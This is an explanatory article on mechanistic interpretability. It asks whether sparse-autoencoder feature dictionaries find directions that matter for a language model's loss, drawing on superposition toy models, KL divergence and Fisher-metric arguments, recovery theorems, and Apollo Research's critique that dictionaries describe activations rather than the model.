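# Whether interpretability feature dictionaries capture directions that matter for model loss

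## Feature dictionaries and what it means for a direction to matter

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, break a trained neural network into parts that people can understand one at a time, to explain how it produces its outputs. For large language models, one common kind of part is the *feature*, a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers that seems to represent something, such as a language, a topic or a point of grammar. Researchers learn these directions from data and collect them in a *feature dictionary*, which may hold thousands or millions of entries.

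Feature dictionaries are usually trained to describe a network's activations compactly and accurately. This training does not directly target the directions that the network's predictions depend on, so a dictionary could describe the activations well and still miss some of those directions. How often this happens in real models is an open question, and answering it requires a more exact definition of "depend on".

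### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model used in many interpretability experiments, this vector has 768 entries.

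GPT-2 is a *transformer*, a stack of alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. Each layer reads from a running sum, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. At the end, a matrix turns the final residual vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

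Researchers mostly describe activations by directions. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in activation space, and an activation $h$ has the component $h \cdot v$ along it, a number that researchers can read, change or remove. The 768 coordinate axes are also directions, but in theory they are no better than any others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with a thought experiment on word vectors. If one multiplies the vectors by a random matrix and the weights that read them by its inverse, all the coordinates change but the network's outputs stay the same. In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that the axes of the residual stream are somewhat special. They tentatively attributed this to a detail of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

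The axes are more likely to be meaningful inside an MLP layer, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or *neuron*, separately. Even there, single neurons are often poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

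A popular explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks that compressed five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

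No two of the pentagon's directions are perpendicular, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of the others. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calculates that if two neighbouring features are both present with strength 1, projecting the activation onto one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is 0.31. The error is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still read each of them back to within a stated error.

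If language models do store features this way, an analyst who records activations has to infer from them alone both the feature directions and which features are present on each token. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

The standard tool for the job is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model under study. Bricken and colleagues write the underlying picture as an equation:

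$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of dictionary entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that entry is active. An entry with its strength and its direction is a *latent*. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths with a linear map followed by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths, to produce a rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

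$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the squared *reconstruction error*. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which drives most strengths to zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers actually want to keep L0 small, which is the average number of latents active on a token. A count has no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of the strengths as a substitute. Some newer designs instead keep only the $k$ strongest latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that, on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active latents from about 100 to about 20 and raised the normalised squared error from 0.03 to 0.13.

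Dictionaries usually have many more latents than the space they describe has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096.

A *transcoder* has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, while an SAE reconstructs its own input. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes transcoder training as matching the layer's input-to-output map under a mean squared error, so the target is still a vector inside the model.

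The SAE objective does not refer to the model's own loss. It contains an activation, its reconstruction and the strengths of the latents, but not the layers that read the activation, the next-token probabilities or the text that actually came next. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) likewise describes the objective as a statement about one layer's activations, with no reference to the maps that produce or consume them. This was the practice in 2023 and still is, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains its dictionaries on a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity term.

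Bricken and colleagues deliberately left the model's output out of training and saw this as an advantage. Because training makes "no use of the downstream effects" of a direction, those effects can be used afterwards to check the result, and a score that plays no part in training is harder to inflate. Two of their three criteria for a good decomposition need this check: people should be able to interpret a latent's effects on later layers, and the latents together should account for a significant part of the layer's function, as measured by the loss. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ guarantees neither. Even a perfect reconstruction, which would preserve the layer's function in full, need not make any single latent's effects interpretable.

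*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) explains that a feature's effect on squared error may correlate only weakly with its effect on the network's performance. This would be harmless if activations consisted of a small, fixed set of true features, because good reconstruction would require finding all of them, however little some affected the output. But larger dictionaries keep splitting latents into finer ones, and in the limit a dictionary could hold one latent per data point. An SAE of practical size can therefore learn only some of the possible features, and because it selects them by squared error, it may leave out ones that matter more to performance.

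### Measuring how much the output changes

Saying that a direction matters for the model's predictions requires a way to change an activation and a way to score the result.

The most familiar score is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the true next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Braun and colleagues report a loss of 3.139 nats for GPT-2 small on their evaluation text, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 4.3% for the true token. A rise of 0.04 nats would lower that to about 4.2%.

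The way to estimate a change in loss that takes the least compute is to use the *gradient*, $\nabla_h L$, a vector that holds the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of the activation. If someone changes $h$ by a small vector $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\nabla_h L \cdot \delta$. Switching off a latent with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ means $\delta = -f_i d_i$, so the estimate is $-f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_h L)$. One backward pass through the model yields this estimate for every latent, which makes the method attractive when a dictionary has a million entries. Anthropic's researchers proposed adding a similar quantity to the SAE objective because, they argued, ordinary dictionary learning "ignores gradients and weights". The estimate can be poor for large changes, since it uses only the slope at the current point. Slopes also have signs, so a direction that raises the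 loss on one token and lowers it on the next can average to zero over a long text, even though both predictions depended on it.

*Ablation* measures the effect instead of estimating it. The researcher sets a latent or component to zero, or to its average value, runs the rest of the model, and records the new loss. Ablating a latent subtracts only that latent's own contribution, $f_i d_i$, whereas ablating a direction removes the activation's entire component along $d_i$, including what other latents with overlapping directions contribute. The two results can differ because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions always has some overlaps. The choice between zero and the mean also matters. If a component is close to 5 on every token, setting it to zero moves the activation far from what the later layers normally receive, while setting it to its mean changes almost nothing.

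*KL divergence* compares two whole distributions. For the original next-token distribution $p$ and the changed distribution $p'$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The true next token plays no role, so KL divergence registers how far a prediction has moved, for better or worse. It is nonetheless a close relative of the loss: if the text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss after an intervention would equal the KL divergence. Real text does not, and an intervention can therefore have a positive KL divergence and still lower the loss.

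For small changes, one formula connects KL divergence directly to the activation:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} G\, \delta$$

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the *output Fisher metric* in two steps. A small change $\delta$ in the activation shifts the logits by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. A small shift $\Delta z$ in the logits produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \Delta z^{\mathsf T} F \Delta z$, where $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}$ is the Fisher matrix of the softmax. Substituting $J\delta$ for $\Delta z$ gives a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \delta^{\mathsf T} G \delta$, where $G = J^{\mathsf T} F J$ is the output Fisher metric.

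There is no first-order term because KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the activation is unchanged. The unchanged activation is therefore a minimum, where the slope is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) adds that $G$ is the exact second derivative at that point. The network's own curvature would normally contribute another term, but that term is multiplied by the slope and so is also zero.

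In a two-token vocabulary, $F$ is smaller when the model is confident, so the same logit shift changes its prediction less. Suppose an intervention raises one token's logit by 0.2. If the model had split its probability evenly, the formula gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.005$ nats. If the split had been 90 to 10, the formula gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.09 \times 0.04 = 0.0018$ nats, and the exact value is 0.0017.

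The G-value of a unit direction $v$, defined as $v^{\mathsf T} G v$, summarises how strongly the output responds to a small push along $v$. The formula is accurate for small steps in real models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared predicted and measured KL divergence for deliberately small steps in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Completely removing a strongly active latent can be a large step, and in that case an actual ablation has to confirm the prediction.

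### Sensitivity, use, coverage and unit

When researchers write that a dictionary's directions "matter", they may have any of four questions in mind.

*Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the activation is pushed along a direction $v$. To measure it, researchers add $\alpha v$ to the activation and record the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions. For small $\alpha$ this is about $\tfrac12 \alpha^2 v^{\mathsf T} G v$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution with respect to the activation. Most pushes change the output at least a little, so the result should be compared with that for a *control direction*, either random or drawn from real activations. A sensitive direction may also play no part in how the model normally runs. If activations never vary along $v$ on real text, pushing along $v$ puts the model in a state it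 does not otherwise enter, and a large response is weak evidence about how the model processes text.

A direction has *use* if removing it on real text raises the loss. Use depends on both the sensitivity and how much activations vary along the direction. If the G-value is about the same on every token, replacing the component along the direction with its mean gives an expected KL divergence of roughly half the variance times the G-value. Otherwise, one has to multiply the squared deviation from the mean by the G-value on each token, then average over tokens and halve the result.

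Average loss can understate the importance of a latent that is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats, which looks negligible, although the latent is among the most important directions in the layer on the tokens where it is active. Redundancy can also hide a direction's importance. If two directions carry the same information, removing either one alone may not change the loss, even though removing both raises it a lot.

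*Coverage* is how well the dictionary as a whole preserves the model's loss. To measure it, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and see how much worse its predictions get. They often express the result as a *loss recovered* score, which compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activation entirely. A dictionary can contain a thousand heavily used directions and still cover the layer poorly if something important remains in the reconstruction error. High coverage also does not guarantee that individual entries are useful. An infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token would amount to a lookup table, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that it could in theory reconstruct perfectly while offering no meaningful insight.

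The hardest of the four questions to test is whether a single direction is a unit that the model computes with. The answer can be no even when the answers to the other three are yes. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures of features. Suppose a model keeps cat and car as separate variables along perpendicular directions, and later layers read each one independently. Suppose also that a dictionary contains the two mixtures. Pushing along either mixture changes the output, removing either one raises the loss, and the two together reconstruct the plane exactly. Yet neither is a *model feature*, a variable that the network's own computation uses.

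The true units of an ordinary language model are unknown, so a learned dictionary can't be checked against them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead uses a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. Researchers can train a dictionary on this model and measure the angle between each true vector and the closest learned direction. The results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

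Levine asks whether an SAE finds the network's own features or only a convenient set of coordinates for describing its activations. Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning recovers the true directions, up to order and scale, when the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Activations in real networks violate those conditions because their features tend to occur together.

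A direction can also be readable without mattering in any of the four senses. Researchers often train a *probe*, a linear readout that predicts some property of the text from the activation. Levine warns that a good probe may have found only a correlation, and that showing the network uses the direction takes an intervention. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, partly to separate what can be read from an activation from what the model uses. The lower levels concern whether a decoder can read a feature's value and whether a method has recovered the feature's direction. The higher levels concern whether the reconstruction can replace the activation (coverage, in the terms used here), whether interventions change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and whether an account predicts counterfactuals it was not fitted to. The survey does not treat meeting one level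 as implying that another is met. For instance, feature values can be readable even when the dictionary that generated them is impossible to identify.

### A worked example with two directions

An example with two directions shows how squared error can be a poor measure of the effect on the output. Activations in some layer vary independently along two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$, whose variances and G-values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. "Dropping" a direction means replacing the activation's component along it with that component's mean.

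| | Direction $u$ | Direction $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activation | 9 | 0.04 |
| G-value | 0.002 | 2 |
| Squared error from dropping it | 9 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence from dropping it | ½ × 9 × 0.002 = 0.009 nats | ½ × 0.04 × 2 = 0.04 nats |

Direction $u$ is 225 times as important as $v$ by squared error, but $v$ is more than four times as important as $u$ by effect on the output. If a dictionary has room for only one of them, keeping $u$ lowers the training objective more than keeping $v$ would, but it also does more damage to the model's predictions.

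Adding latents does not necessarily help, because the sparsity penalty works against small components. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each have their own latent and $\lambda = 1$. For a typical deviation of size 3 along $u$, leaving the latent off gives a squared error of 9, while a strength of 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a total of 2.75, so the latent stays on. For a typical deviation of size 0.2 along $v$, leaving the latent off gives a squared error of only 0.04, while representing the deviation in full gives a penalty of 0.2. Turning the latent on at any strength raises the total, so it stays off.

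Sensitivity and use also differ in this example. A push of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 nats along $v$ and by 0.00001 nats along $u$, a thousandfold difference. On real text, dropping $v$ raises the loss only 4.4 times as much as dropping $u$, because activations vary much more along $u$. If the variance along $u$ had been 40, dropping either direction would have raised the loss by 0.04 nats. With any higher variance, the model would have used $u$ more than $v$, even though the loss would still have been a thousand times less sensitive to $u$. An experiment that pushes along directions by a fixed amount can therefore rank the same two directions in the opposite order from one that ablates them on real text, even if both experiments are correct.

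The example shows that the disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. A move of size 3 along $u$ may also be too large for the second-order formula, in which case only a real ablation would determine its effect on the loss. There is some reason to expect variance and importance to go together in trained models, since later layers learn to use the activations that earlier layers produce. Jack Lindsey, writing in Anthropic's updates, supposes that SAE directions probably concentrate in the more important dimensions because training fits them to the model's activity. He therefore considers random directions a weak baseline for judging them.

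### Three views

Even if researchers agree on these definitions, they disagree about what dictionaries find. One view, which grows out of work by Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, is that activations have sparse structure because networks compute with sparse features, so a dictionary that captures this structure will mostly find directions the model uses. Bricken and colleagues are themselves more cautious, and stay agnostic on whether features are real constituents of a model or a convenient description. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues instead that decomposing activations in isolation tends to yield "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". Features of the activations are patterns in the data that persist in the activations whether or not any later layer uses them.

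The remaining view is that a direction's importance should be defined from the start by how much it changes the model's output. Braun and colleagues train dictionaries to minimize KL divergence for this reason, and Picozzi argues that next-token distributions have a natural measure of distance but activations do not. Apollo Research and the advocates of output-based measures agree that squared error is the wrong criterion. But a mixture such as "cat plus car" can change the output as much as a true variable does, so measuring output change does not by itself show whether a direction is one of the model's true units, which is Apollo Research's main concern.

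## The case that dictionaries find directions the model uses

The hopeful view starts from the idea that a network's own training has already separated useful features from useless ones. If so, an SAE can do without the loss and only has to find what the network stored. The argument has four steps:

1. Training on the loss makes a network spend its limited capacity on features that improve its predictions.
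2. Those features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token, and the network stores each as a direction.
3. Dictionary learning can recover sparse directions from activations alone.
4. The recovered directions are therefore the useful ones, and squared error is a fair proxy for usefulness.

### What a small network stores and what it drops

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition are simple enough to analyse by hand. The input to such a network is a list of $n$ features. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m < n$ dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then rebuilds it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} h + b)$. Training minimises a weighted squared error:

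$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The researchers set each importance $I_i$ by hand to stand in for how much a real network's predictions would improve if it represented that feature accurately. The column $W_i$ gives the feature's direction, and its squared length $\|W_i\|^2$ measures how strongly the model stores the feature.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

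Storing a feature reduces its term in the first sum in proportion to the feature's importance, but overlap between directions increases the second sum. In this linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features at a length of about 1 and drops the rest.

The ReLU removes some of the interference between overlapping features. If two features have opposite directions and only one is active, the interference on the other is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are active, which is rare for sparse features.

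Suppose two features share one dimension, with importances 1 and 0.1, and each is active with probability $p$. If the network stores only the more important feature and always outputs the average value of the other, its expected loss is $0.1\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it stores both in opposite directions, with no bias, its expected loss is $1.1\,p^2/6$. Storing only one gives a lower loss at $p = 0.2$ (0.0057 against 0.0073), but storing both gives a lower loss at $p = 0.1$ (0.0018 against 0.0031). Elhage and colleagues saw similarly sharp switches when they trained such networks across a range of sparsities and relative importances.

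A feature's frequency also affects how the network arranges features. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The other directions moved closer to it, and once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) analyze how a network allocates its limited dimensions among features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies. Each capacity is between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the optimal allocation, a little extra capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions with others. They solve the allocation problem exactly for a network that has to output $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$,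 where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The solution depends on the kurtosis $k$, the average of $x_i^4$ for features with unit variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. When $k$ is above 3, the network drops features with importance $v_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$, gives a whole dimension to each feature with $v_i > \lambda$, and makes those in between share dimensions. The threshold $\lambda$ depends on how scarce dimensions are. With $k = 11$ and $\lambda = 1$, a feature of importance 0.1 gets no dimension, one of importance 0.6 gets half a dimension, and one of importance 2 gets a whole dimension.

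In this model, the network also stores more important features more strongly, and the squared length is exactly $v_i$ for a feature with its own dimension. This is because the weights that write a feature into the hidden layer also fix its size in the output, so the network has no other way to give an important feature a larger effect. In Elhage and colleagues' network, the target is $x_i$ whatever the feature's importance, so the squared length is about 1 for nearly every stored feature. Importance determines whether that network stores a feature but has little influence on how strongly.

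Both models support the claim that networks use capacity for useful features, but they give less support to the claim that whatever a network drops is useless. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and still describes a regime in which the network drops some of them. Training settings also matter. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that superposition is stronger with less weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. When two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one direction, Elhage and colleagues' network stores their sum and drops their difference, so the stored direction is useful but is a mixture like "cat plus car".

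### Why features might be sparse directions

The argument for sparsity is that most things a model could detect in text are absent from most text. Elhage and colleagues point out that few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and they guess that people with a modest public presence, such as some of the paper's authors, come up less than once in a million tokens.

The argument for directions is that later layers can extract them in one step, because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A feature stored nonlinearly would take more layers to extract. Word vectors offer some evidence, since "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that most representations are linear, and accept that nonlinear ones are possible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes activations as lying on curved surfaces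 that an SAE covers with flat patches. If so, a latent could be one patch of a larger structure and not a feature in its own right.

### When dictionary learning can recover the directions

If researchers already knew the feature directions, working out which features are active would be a standard problem in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Candès and Romberg (2006), in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, proved that the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the number of active entries but only logarithmically with the signal's length. Levine gives a version suited to neural networks, in which a convex program exactly recovers every code with at most $s$ active features if the dictionary roughly preserves the length of any code with up to $2s$ of them. Random directions meet this condition with high probability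 once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $s \log(M/s)$, where $M$ is the number of features. For 40 active features out of 4,096, $s \log(M/s)$ is about 185, well below the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, although multiplying by the constant could bring the requirement above 768.

Interpretability researchers don't know the directions, however, and the guarantees for learning them require much stronger assumptions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) covers only dictionaries with as many entries as dimensions, which excludes superposition. It assumes that each entry is active independently of the others, with a normally distributed strength. The number of active entries must also grow at least slightly more slowly than the square root of the dimension. In 768 dimensions, the limit is about 11, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

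For dictionaries with more entries than dimensions, *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) allows the number of active entries to grow no faster than the fourth root of the dimension for approximate recovery and the fifth root for exact recovery. In 768 dimensions, those roots are about 5 and 4, ignoring constants. Researchers commonly let dozens of latents be active in a layer of that size. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so dictionary learning could still work well with that many active latents, though the theorems give no reason to expect it to.

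The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because features in text plainly occur together. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) relaxes it by requiring random combinations of active entries in only some of the samples and allowing any combination in the rest. Ordinary text may not contain even that random portion. One open problem Levine lists is when an SAE-style objective recovers co-occurring directions and when it merges them into one.

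In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified SAE generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The last two have opposite directions, so the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly even though they are wrong and make the strongest feature look weaker than the first.

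This example is less damaging for directions than for strengths, since the SAE has all three true directions. Later layers couldn't recover the values 1.0 and 0.8 from that activation either, because the network had already lost that information. A more serious gap is that, outside the extremely sparse case, Cui and colleagues show that the true directions are one optimum of the reconstruction loss, but not that they are the only one. However, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified SAE training algorithm recovers all the features if the activations follow an assumed statistical model.

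If SAEs recover the true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts should find the same dictionary. This can be tested without knowing the true features. Nelson and colleagues did so on a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and the average cosine similarity within pairs was 0.81, an angle of about 36°. Of the latents active in either SAE, only about 40% were active in both. Random directions in this space would be close to perpendicular, so the SAEs are clearly finding shared structure, but they aren't converging on one set of directions.

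Nelson and colleagues also built an SAE with a more powerful encoder. It reached a similarity of 0.999 between runs on synthetic data made from independent random features, but only 0.80 on Pythia. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of optimisation. Other explanations are that Pythia's activations, unlike the synthetic data, may not be sums of a fixed set of sparse features, that too many features may be active at once, or that some directions may be too similar to tell apart. Nobody can check these conditions directly in a language model without already knowing its features. Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the dictionary is correct, since both SAEs could converge on the same wrong one.

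### A prediction from computation in superposition

The hopeful view also predicts how a network should respond when someone disturbs its activations. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and found that it could do useful computation on sparse features while they were in superposition. A network that does this through many layers has to keep interference from building up. A simple way is for a later neuron to take the dot product of the activation with a particular direction, subtract a threshold and apply a ReLU, which turns any dot product below the threshold into zero.

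Suppose later layers read 20,000 roughly random unit directions in a 768-dimensional space. A random push of length $\epsilon$ changes a typical reading by about $\epsilon/\sqrt{768}$, or $0.04\epsilon$, and the most affected reading by only about $0.15\epsilon$. A push of the same length along one of the directions changes its reading by the full $\epsilon$. The network should therefore tolerate small random pushes but respond to much smaller pushes along its true features.

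Stefan Heimersheim, working at Apollo Research, derived two predictions from this. Real activations should sit on plateaus where small random pushes barely change the output, and pushes along feature directions should leave the plateau sooner. Early experiments on GPT-2 small seemed to confirm both predictions, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in the result about directions.

If a feature is inactive, a tiny push along its direction stays below the threshold, just as a random push does, so its G-value could be as low as that of a random direction. An active feature is already past its threshold, so even a tiny push should have an effect. The prediction is also poor at separating features from mixtures, because a push along an equal mixture of two perpendicular features changes each feature's reading by $0.71\epsilon$, still far more than a random push does.

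Inspecting the weights is not an easy substitute for such experiments. Some connections between features arise from superposition rather than useful computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour beyond single examples.

### The weakest step: from stored to important

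The weakest step in the argument is the use of squared error as a proxy. Even if a network stores only useful features and an SAE can find their directions, the proxy is fair only if the variance along each direction is proportional to its importance.

In Elhage and colleagues' network, missing a feature can affect an SAE's loss and the network's loss differently. Suppose two equally frequent features each have their own dimension, with importances of 1 and 0.1. Both have a squared length of about 1, so activations vary equally along their directions, and missing either one raises the SAE's loss by the same amount. But missing the first raises the network's loss ten times as much as missing the second.

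More generally, what a network computes does not determine how large its features are. In a footnote on their absolute-value network, Elhage and colleagues observe that scaling up the weights into a hidden unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the model's output unchanged. If the factor is 3, the feature's variance is multiplied by nine and its G-value is divided by nine. Dropping the feature changes the output exactly as much as before, but the squared error from dropping it is nine times as large. This rescaling is more limited in a transformer's residual stream, because the model normalises the size of the whole vector before each layer uses it, so enlarging one feature shrinks the others.

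Weight decay could restore some of the connection between a feature's variance and its effect on the loss. Suppose a feature needs a total gain $c$, the product of a writing weight $a$ and a reading weight $b$. The penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when both weights equal $\sqrt{c}$. The variance and the G-value then each grow in proportion to $c$, while the effect of dropping the feature grows as $c^2$. The model that Scherlis and colleagues solved follows the same pattern. The feature's squared length is $v_i$, and dropping the feature raises the loss in proportion to $v_i^2$. In such networks, squared error understates the gap between major and minor features but still ranks equally frequent features correctly.

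Feature frequency may also help dictionaries find the directions that matter. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses a model in which more frequent features are more important. Frequent features also tend to contribute more variance, so minimising squared error would favour the important directions. It would work less well for features that are rare but have a large effect when present.

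A defender of the hopeful view can also drop the claim of proportionality. If everything a network stores is useful, a dictionary that finds every stored direction doesn't need to rank them. But the dictionary would have to be large and accurate enough to leave nothing out, and an SAE of practical size is unlikely to be.

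## The case that dictionaries describe the activations and not the model

The hopeful view assumes that training a network removes useless structure from its activations before anyone trains an SAE on them. In January 2025, Apollo Research argued that the activations probably still contain a lot of structure that later layers never use. The argument applies to every method that decomposes one layer's activations without looking at how later layers use them. These methods include SAEs, single-neuron analysis and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most.

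The post roughly defines features of the activations as the ones that describe a layer's activations in the fewest bits, and features of the model as the ones that make a causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. In this graph, each feature is a node, and an edge means that one feature helps to compute another. Recorded activations are enough to find features of the activations, but finding features of the model also takes information about the network's computations.

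A dictionary can describe a model's activations without describing how the model uses them. Suppose researchers freeze the lower half of a network and train two different upper halves on top of it, for two unrelated tasks. The activations at the join are the same in both networks, so an SAE trained there gives the same dictionary for both, even if the upper halves read entirely different directions. Language models are trained differently, with all their layers learning together, so the later layers influence what the earlier ones write. How much of that influence shows up in the statistics of the activations is an empirical question, and Apollo Research describes four ways in which it might not.

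### Patterns in the data that the model ignores

In the post's first example, a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes some function of them. Every data point lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as independent and does not use the curve. An SAE with enough latents could assign one latent to each stretch of the curve, and a researcher might conclude that the network tracks position along it.

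Apollo Research expects the same in language models because text reflects far more regularities of the world than a finite network can learn to use. Activations are transformations of the text, so many of the unused regularities remain in them. Looking at several layers at once doesn't necessarily help. If a layer only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a transcoder trained on that layer can still split the curve into stretches and predict the rotated version of each. A commenter raised this case, and Apollo Research agreed that ordinary transcoders have the problem too.

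Another commenter proposed testing each direction by intervention, since pushing along a pattern that the model ignores should not change its output in the expected way. This test exposes directions that no later layer uses. But a latent for one stretch of the curve would pass, because its direction mixes $x$ and $y$, and the network uses both. Like "cat plus car", the latent affects the output but is not a single unit of the network's computation. A stricter test would change $x$ while holding $y$ fixed, which takes the activation off the curve, and check that the network still computes the same function. To design that test, researchers must already suspect that $x$ and $y$ are the real variables.

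### Curves cut into segments

The second problem arises even when the network uses the structure. Suppose activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents might assign each latent to a tiny segment of the curve, while the network represents the curve with 100 directions. The network's directions might be coarser than the SAE's over most of the curve and much finer over a few stretches that matter for its predictions. The SAE has no information about which stretches matter. Apollo Research reports a real example of such segments in GPT-2 small, where SAEs trained on the first layer's input find a set of latents that encode a token's position in the text.

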